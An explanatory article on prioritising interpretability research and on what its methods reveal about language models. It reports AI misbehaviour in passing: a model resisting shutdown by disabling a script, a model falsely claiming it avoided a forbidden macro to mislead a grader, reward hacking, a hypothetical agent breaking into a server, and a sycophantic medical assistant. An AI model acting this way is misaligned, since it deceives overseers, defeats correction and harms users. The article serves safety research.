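# How to allocate interpretability research across model capability, deployment risk and incidents

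## What interpretability research is and what there is to allocate

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an AI model by examining the model's internal computation. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and a few specialised firms, and their motives range from scientific curiosity to the hope of catching dangerous behaviour before it does damage. There are far more models and behaviours than they can examine, so someone has to choose which to study first. A sensible choice depends on what the research involves and the resources it requires.

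### Why the code does not give the reasons

An ordinary program follows instructions that programmers wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer can find the lines of code responsible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to contrast ordinary software with language models, for which nobody wrote the corresponding lines. Developers choose the general design of the network, the training data and a learning algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the model's outputs score better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. The program that runs the finished model is readable, but it consists of instructions for multiplying and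 adding those numbers, and the instructions are the same whether the output is a legal summary or a poem.

The numbers are of two kinds, parameters and activations. Parameters hold what the model has learned and normally stay fixed while people use it. The network computes activations as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. An engineer with full access can print all these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

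Some artificial neurons, the small computing units of a network, respond to a single concept. Early work on image models found neurons for cars and others for wheels. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. This is probably because the network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, although Barez and colleagues stress that this explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts a person can name. A feature usually spreads over many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one step of a computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify these parts and how they interact to produce behaviour.

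### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An experiment illustrates these terms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". It could have produced the same output by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by reproducing the ending of a similar sentence from its training data.

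To find out, the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million features, to approximate the original's computation in more readable parts. They then traced which features strengthened which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the idea of a capital then strengthened features that push the model towards the word "Austin". A more direct "shortcut" operated alongside this two-step route.

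So far this finding was only about the substitute network, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the Texas step to reach its answer.

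Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and an overseer can read it. Haiku wrote none here, so the Texas step never appeared in writing. Black-box methods use only a model's outputs and written reasoning. A black-box tester could have tried fifty cities and recorded how often the answer was right. White-box methods also inspect the model's internals, which was necessary to find or replace the Texas step. The black-box test takes far fewer resources and is often sufficient. Barez and colleagues regard such testing as essential for quick screening and for deciding which behaviours deserve a closer look.

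The Dallas result is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Explaining a one-word answer to a nine-word prompt required a purpose-built network of 30 million features and researchers who labelled and grouped the relevant ones by hand.

### The resources and the people who control them

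Researchers' time is the most obvious scarce resource. Detailed analysis of a model's internals takes longer per question than behavioural testing, and the experiments are harder to set up. Managers also can't move researchers around freely, since someone with years of experience in tracing circuits may be much less useful in another field, but this constraint is looser than it looks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind found its members' skills transferred well to neglected safety problems outside the field's traditional scope.

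Computing time is another resource to allocate. Training a substitute network of the kind used on the Dallas prompt can take thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with nine billion parameters, according to Barez and colleagues, and the leading models are far larger.

Access to models is also a resource. White-box work requires reading and altering a model's activations, but customers who use a model over the internet normally receive only text. Anyone can download and study a model whose developer has published its parameters. For other models, the developer decides who may look inside, and unreleased models are the hardest to access. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. During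 such a pause, a company's most advanced models may exist only on its own computers, and outsiders can study them only by arrangement with the company.

Funding pays for researchers' time and computing time, but it does not reliably secure access to models. A foundation can double a university group's budget, and the group may still be unable to inspect the internals of the model it most wants to study.

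Several kinds of organisation make the decisions:

- AI laboratories employ large interpretability teams and hold the models. Their priorities can shift quickly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team moved within a year from a long-term programme of fully explaining neural networks towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn a year earlier.
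- Specialised companies sell or develop interpretability tools. OpenAI held talks with one of them, Goodfire, about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A deal of that sort can redirect a whole team's effort at a stroke.
- Foundations pay for outside research and can influence its agenda. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, coordinated Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several nonprofits, among other places.
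- Public bodies give grants, run their own testing institutes and write rules. Amodei thinks it too early for governments to require interpretability tests, but would have them require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.
- Academics choose their own questions and train the next researchers. Amodei argues that the field suits them because much of it needs no huge computing resources.

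No decision-maker on this list controls everything. A laboratory can assign ten people to an unreleased model at short notice, but it has to consider its commercial priorities. A foundation or ministry has more freedom in what it supports but less access to models. The practical answer to which models to study first can therefore depend on who is deciding.

### Three criteria for choosing

Three criteria recur in arguments about where the effort should go. Ranking by capability means studying the most capable models first. Ranking by deployment risk means starting with the models whose use could do the most harm, given what they can access, what people use them for and how serious an error would be. Ranking by incidents means starting with failures that have already happened and the models involved.

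Ranking models by capability, deployment risk or incidents can put different models first. Imagine a laboratory with one interpretability team free for six months. Its newest model is also its most capable, and a few dozen of its own mathematicians use it on computers with no outside connection. An older and much weaker model answers patients' questions for a national health service several million times a month. A third model, a coding agent of middling ability, broke into another company's server last month during a security test that was supposed to be contained. A manager who ranks by capability would assign the team to the mathematicians' model. One who ranks by deployment risk would choose the health service's model, and one who ranks by incidents would choose the coding agent.

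There is a case for studying the health adviser even though an old model seems unlikely to hold surprises, because a model can cause harm without being very capable. Barez and colleagues sketch a medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees it was probably just stress when the patient objects. Across millions of conversations, a fault like that could injure many people without any incident report reaching the developer.

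The three criteria can agree. If the laboratory connected its newest model to hospital systems and the model then tampered with patient records, it would be the choice under all three. Even then, choosing a model does not settle which of its behaviours to study, or whether interpretability is the right tool. For example, some extra training and a round of ordinary tests might be enough to deal with the health adviser's habit of giving in.

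### Marginal value

A decision-maker also needs to know the marginal value of research, which is the benefit of one more unit of effort given the work already under way. This value can differ sharply from the importance of the problem.

Suppose, for example, that faults in the mathematicians' model account for 100 units of expected harm and faults in the health adviser account for 40. Ten researchers already study the mathematicians' model, and an eleventh would reduce the expected harm by 1 unit. Nobody studies the health adviser, and the first researcher to do so would reduce the expected harm by 5 units. The next researcher should therefore study the health adviser, even though the mathematicians' model is the bigger problem. After a few more researchers join, the easy discoveries there will run out, and at some point adding a researcher to the mathematicians' model will reduce harm more.

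Economists have a general form of this rule. Let b₁(x₁) be the harm prevented by x₁ months of research on one problem, and b₂(x₂) the harm prevented by x₂ months on another. If each extra month on a problem prevents less harm than the one before, a fixed total of months prevents the most harm when the marginal values are equal, b₁′(x₁) = b₂′(x₂), provided both problems get some effort. If they were unequal, moving some work from the problem with the lower marginal value to the other would prevent more harm.

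The assumption of falling returns does not always hold in interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, though one could still be in the other 70%. If the aim is to rule deception out, the early months of work achieve little and the final ones a great deal, so a small grant could be nearly wasted while a large one would be worthwhile. The early months may well be the most productive if the aim is instead to find one known fault.

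This is why agreeing that interpretability is important does little to settle how to allocate research. Amodei argues that advanced AI will be central to the economy and national security, and that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works. A reader can accept this and still not know whether the next million dollars should go to interpretability, behavioural testing or better safety training, or which model the money should cover. Barez and colleagues, who are specialists in the field, warn that overinvestment in mechanistic interpretability could leave AI systems less safe overall if it displaced measures that reduce risk sooner. They advise investors to compare the marginal safety improvement with what the same resources could achieve elsewhere before committing large sums.

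Amodei does offer arguments about the value of additional interpretability research. One is that interpretability gets less attention than new model releases. Another is that it is in a race with the growing intelligence of models, which would make work done now worth more than the same work later. Nanda and colleagues explicitly make a recommendation at the margin, that more of the researchers who share their goals should take a pragmatic approach, choosing problems by what interpretability specialists are comparatively good at and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Their recommendation is compatible with some researchers continuing to pursue a complete explanation of how models work.

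Marginal value is difficult to estimate. Nobody observes the accident that research prevented, results can take years to prove useful, and a discovery about one model may not carry over to the next. Barez and colleagues add that the basic premise, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, remains largely untested. Decision-makers use capability, deployment risk and past incidents partly because these are easier to observe than the harm an extra researcher would prevent.

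## What current methods can reveal in large models

Estimating the marginal value of studying a model requires some idea of what the study could find, which depends on the method. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most current tools build on features learned by a second network, on directions in a model's activations, or on a separate model that describes activations in words. Few build on the model's own neurons, though several researchers argued in autumn 2026 that more should.

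All these methods analyze the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, and the model computes the next token from the final version. Let h be the list at one token after one layer. In a large model h has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept can correspond to a direction.

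### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

W₁ is a table of learned numbers, b₁ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The list f has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any given token. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

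ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts both tables and both lists of offsets to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ, grows with the total strength of the active features, and the designer chooses λ. Suppose the network could rebuild an activation about equally well from two features with strengths 3 and 2, or from forty features with strength 1 each. The penalty would be 5λ for the two features and 40λ for the forty, so training favours the two. Designers usually fix the length of the columns of W₂, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

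Training produces numbered features without names. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages where a feature is strongest and propose a name such as "Texas" or "bugs in code". The name is an interpretation, so it can be wrong even when the mathematics is right.

The best-known result comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in it, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features found covered at most 3% of the model's concepts. Anthropic has since used sparse autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6, and in June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant averaged over whole turns of a conversation. Opus 4.6 shows how capable a model the method has been used on, but not how large, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

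The reconstruction error contains whatever the features miss, and it can matter a great deal. Researchers can measure its effect by replacing h with ĥ inside a running model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. That estimate rests on extrapolation and on autoencoders that are now two years old. Still, it is a reason not to judge a method by the percentage of activation it reconstructs, because a small loss can remove much of what separates a good model from a mediocre one.

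A sparse autoencoder can also lack the features an investigator needs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one on general text and used it on a modified version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had taught this version to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a supposed tendency to reward chocolate in recipes. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for exploiting the scoring system, which was the behavior an investigator would need to find.

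### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs do this for a single prompt, and they are the method behind the Dallas example. After training the substitute network, researchers run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

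where aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. If a Dallas feature has strength 4 and its connection to a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature. The researchers then discard the weak connections and group related features before they intervene on the original model.

The sums are this neat only because researchers hold part of the computation fixed. A mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on, and researchers don't try to explain that selection in the standard graphs. The graphs can therefore show that information about Texas reached the last word of the prompt, but not why it was selected. Anything the substitute network failed to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error.

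Graphs have nonetheless revealed computation that nobody could have seen in the output. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists poetry planning and circuits shared between languages among the discoveries in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line.

In a later case, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum before its release and told it to use a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The safety question was whether it was deceiving the user or had overlooked the tool's result. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. When the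 model wrote its answer, it drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that it relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. They found signs that it registered the discrepancy as it answered, but none that it had planned to deceive. The graph was useful because a developer would fix this problem differently from a plan to mislead users.

The graph still explains only one sum with one rigged tool. To find out whether the model treats search results or medical databases the same way, a team would have to build more graphs or test the hypothesis behaviourally. Many attempts also fail; on Haiku, only one in four gave satisfying insight.

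### Superposition and the return to single neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several concepts, and they train substitute networks to get around this problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them almost perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation from the explanation, because a neuron could respond to several concepts for other reasons. For instance, a network might give every concept an exactly perpendicular direction but spread each direction across several neurons.

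Two neurons can represent three concepts in superposition if the concepts have directions of length 1 at angles of 120° to one another. When one concept is present, a later layer that measures the neurons' activation vector h along that concept's direction gets 1. Along each of the other directions it gets −½, which ReLU turns into zero, so only the concept that is present registers. When two concepts are present, the layer gets ½ for each of them and −1 for the absent one, so the signal is weaker but still usable. When all three are present, the directions cancel out, h is zero and the information is lost.

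Representing concepts as nearly perpendicular directions works when the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs. Large networks can fit far more concepts this way, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If networks do this, each neuron contributes to many unrelated directions, so there is little point in studying it alone. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes a passage showing that Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet started from this assumption, which made sparse autoencoders the natural tool for recovering the directions.

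In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had taken a wrong turn. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. In a famous example from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination. Much of the early work relied on the image model InceptionV1, and the essay attributes the messiness of that model's last layer to design faults. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

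The essay's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it grows. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these meanings would call them unrelated.

Each neuron in a current language model has a gate, which controls whether the neuron has much effect, and a second reading of the residual stream, which can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the result, times a fixed vector w, to the residual stream, so it can push the model along w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained.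 An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The Qwen percentages depend heavily on how much weak activity is ignored and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata offers them only as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical paper, followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to imitate a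 neuron's strong activity reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although the usual test, which considers only what makes a neuron fire, would class it as polysemantic. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually means altering many neurons, but most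 of these represent something related to the fact.

The 1% covers only neurons that contribute to more than one concept at once, so a neuron could contribute one concept in a legal text and an unrelated one in a recipe without counting toward it. Still, the finding suggests that an investigator who looks at a neuron on a particular prompt will usually find a single contribution to explain.

Critics have replied that readable neurons needn't add up to a readable model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According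 to the paper, Goodfire left one always-active expert out of its count, and including it raises the share of active neurons the same model keeps from roughly 8% to about 18%. The critics' point is the more useful side of the dispute for a buyer of research. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had a perfect label, explaining one token would involve hundreds of thousands of them, unless most could be ignored for the question at hand.

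Older evidence for superposition also still holds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It found many features packed into combinations of neurons in early layers, and what looked like dedicated neurons in middle layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons gave better explanations than single neurons in AlexNet, although AlexNet is a small and very old image model by today's standards.

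A middle position may be the most defensible. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, neurons can be readable while an autoencoder remains useful for the residual stream.

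Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies several tests that researchers use, such as whether the unit fires on related inputs or plays one causal role, and observes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron is an example. No one outside Goodfire has yet checked the 90% figure. Cammarata claims similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but without measurements as detailed as those for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

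Neurons are practical to study because they are already part of the model, so a small team can do this kind of work on any downloadable model without first training a large autoencoder. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text, steer behaviour and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in open models. It also examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This matters to a regulator who relies on a developer's assurance that a model has forgotten such material.

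### Probes and steering

When an overseer already knows what to look for, a probe is usually the cheapest way to find it. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in the activations:

p = σ(v·h + b)

A probe multiplies each entry of the model's activation vector h by a learned weight from v, adds the results and an offset b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for deception, a team would collect activations from replies known to be honest and replies known to be deceptive, then fit v and b to tell them apart. Running the probe takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while the model itself takes billions, so model size is hardly an obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention probes and sparse autoencoders as methods that might need little enough computation to run on every token while a leading model is in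 training.

Labelled examples are harder to get. A team can build a probe only for a property it has thought of and can recognise, and examples of real deception by advanced models are rare. Staged examples can mislead: if all the deceptive replies happen to be about money, the probe may detect mentions of money instead of deception. Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present in h, not that the model uses it.

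Steering tests whether it does. Researchers choose a direction v and add it to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another that differs only in the concept of interest. Anthropic's auditors did this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt announcing a test and a matched control, to make the model more or less inclined to treat a situation as an evaluation.

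A change in behaviour is better evidence than a probe's reading, but it isn't conclusive. Strong steering can garble a model's output, and a large push in any direction may change an answer. Good experiments therefore compare the chosen direction with a random one of equal size. A feature that is easy to detect may still have little influence on behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will work for steering. Research plans should therefore budget separately for detecting a concept and for controlling it.

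### The Jacobian lens

Probes require someone to name the concept in advance, but the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, lists candidate words for any activation. It builds on the older logit lens. At the final layer, a model multiplies the activation h by a fixed matrix, W_U, to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to h at earlier layers, where it often returns nonsense because those layers represent concepts differently from the final layer.

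*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this with calculus. If someone nudges an activation at layer ℓ slightly, the final activations change, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each final entry changes per unit of each nudge. Averaging these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts gives

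J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

where t is the token with the nudge and t′ is the same token or a later one. The lens then reads an activation as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, on average over many contexts. Averaging is essential because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from how the model uses that concept in a particular sentence.

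In one demonstration, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. As the model copied the sentence, the lens returned "orange" at several layers partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". None of this appeared in the output. In other examples, the lens picked up a bug in code the model was reading and the model's recognition that a set of search results contained hidden instructions.

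The researchers also altered the model's internal representations. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the one for rugby made the model answer "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance but had most of the influence on what the model reported. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The researchers compare the expressible part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious thought in humans, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

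*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, found the experiments on multi-step reasoning especially convincing. They test whether a model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" identifies France as a separate step or produces "Paris" from a vague sense of Frenchness plus the idea of a capital. If there is no separate step, swapping the France direction should work about as well as swapping the Paris direction. In the relevant layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective. On some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the reviewer's team found the two swaps about equally effective, so the evidence for a separate step is weaker there.

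The lens also needs little data and computing power. The review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 short prompts, where Anthropic had used 1,000. A rougher version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips. A university group with access to an open model could run the method on a modest grant. Anthropic's own experiments went up to Claude Opus 4.6.

The basic lens's main limitation is that it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, and in the replication, the reviewer's team noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" when the model met an ambiguous sentence. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but if English-language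 models perform a similar step, a lens restricted to single English tokens could miss it. The review also stresses that the lens finds the quantities in a computation but reveals little about how the model calculates them. It recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words is still a poor description of a complicated state. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce several short paragraphs instead. They follow the same plan as sparse autoencoders, with a passage of text in place of the list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description z. Another copy, cut off at the layer under study, is the reconstructor. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average reconstruction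 error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since its correct answer is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely. Progress shows in the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the description is no more use than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

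This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To guard against this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text that another Claude model had written, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The initial training brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, as one would expect if the ordinary meaning carries the information.

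During testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the method helped to explain why. In one conversation that drew a Russian reply, the user had mentioned vodka, but this did not appear to be the cause. The method's descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. The model seemed to have classified the user early on as a non-native English speaker. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English and an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This gave the developer something it could repair, which is more useful than a description of the fault alone.

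Researchers have also applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. In one programming task during training, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The method's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test how the change affects the model's behaviour. In a toy experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random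 direction. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour did not reappear in the public version of the model.

Descriptions can include false details, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur over neighbouring tokens. Descriptions may also miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A description of what the model represents at one point doesn't show the steps that led there, and researchers still need attribution graphs to trace them.

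The other drawback is the amount of computation required. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage alone used 16 high-end chips for a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require around five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine, and they may miss the parts that matter.

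### Matching the method to the question

A funder seldom needs the method that is best in general. The methods work well in sequence. With the rigged calculation tool, a natural language autoencoder suggested the explanation and an attribution graph supported it. A proposal that budgets only for finding an explanation leaves the more expensive work of testing it to someone else.

| Question a funder might ask | Best current method | How far to trust the answer |
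|---|---|---|
| Does a known warning sign appear in a model's everyday use? | A probe | Fairly far on cases like its labelled examples, much less on new kinds of case. A positive reading doesn't explain the cause. |
| Why does a model behave in a way nobody can explain? | A natural language autoencoder, or the Jacobian lens if money is short | As a source of leads. Another method, or the training data, should confirm them. |
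| What is a model working out without writing it down? | The Jacobian lens, followed by swaps of the concepts it finds | Well for single-word concepts when a swap changes the answer as predicted. Silence from the lens means little. |
| How did a model reach one particular answer? | An attribution graph, followed by interventions on the original model | Well for that prompt if the interventions succeed. Many attempts give no clear answer, and other prompts need their own tests. |
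| Does a particular concept influence behaviour? | Steering, with a random direction for comparison | Moderately to well if the change is specific and the output stays coherent. |
| Did retraining an open model remove dangerous knowledge or hide it? | A comparison of neurons before and after | With some caution. The work is recent and covers few models. |
| Which concepts does a model represent? | A sparse autoencoder | As a partial inventory with unpredictable gaps. |
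| Is a model free of hidden goals? | None | No current method can rule them out. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability by an amount nobody can yet calculate. |

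## How to test whether a method deserves more funding

A named feature, a tidy graph or a fluent paragraph about a model's activations can look like understanding whether or not it is. Someone deciding whether to pay for more work on a method needs to know what it lets people do that they couldn't already do more cheaply. The test has five steps:

1. Name the real goal. It might be to catch a future model that deceives its users, which nobody can test directly because the model doesn't exist yet.
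2. Choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on which success is evidence of progress toward that goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every careful liar, so its score would be poor evidence.
3. Run the simplest baseline, meaning the cheapest existing method that might do the job. Usually this is prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a linear probe.
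4. Test on cases the researchers have not seen, including some that differ in kind from those they used to develop the method.
5. Run the method on a control where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random parameters. If it still produces an explanation, its other explanations are worth less.

The baseline can be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before the end. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it not to interfere. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

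### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

The same team had learned the value of baselines from a disappointing result. By early 2025 it had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are hard to evaluate because nobody knows a language model's true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a comparison of sparse autoencoders with baselines on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help causing harm.

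The researchers began by predicting that a linear probe would do at least as well as a sparse probe on familiar prompts, and that the sparse probe might do better on new kinds of prompts. A linear probe uses every entry of an activation, so it can fit accidents of its training data. A sparse probe uses only one or a few autoencoder features, which should make this less likely.

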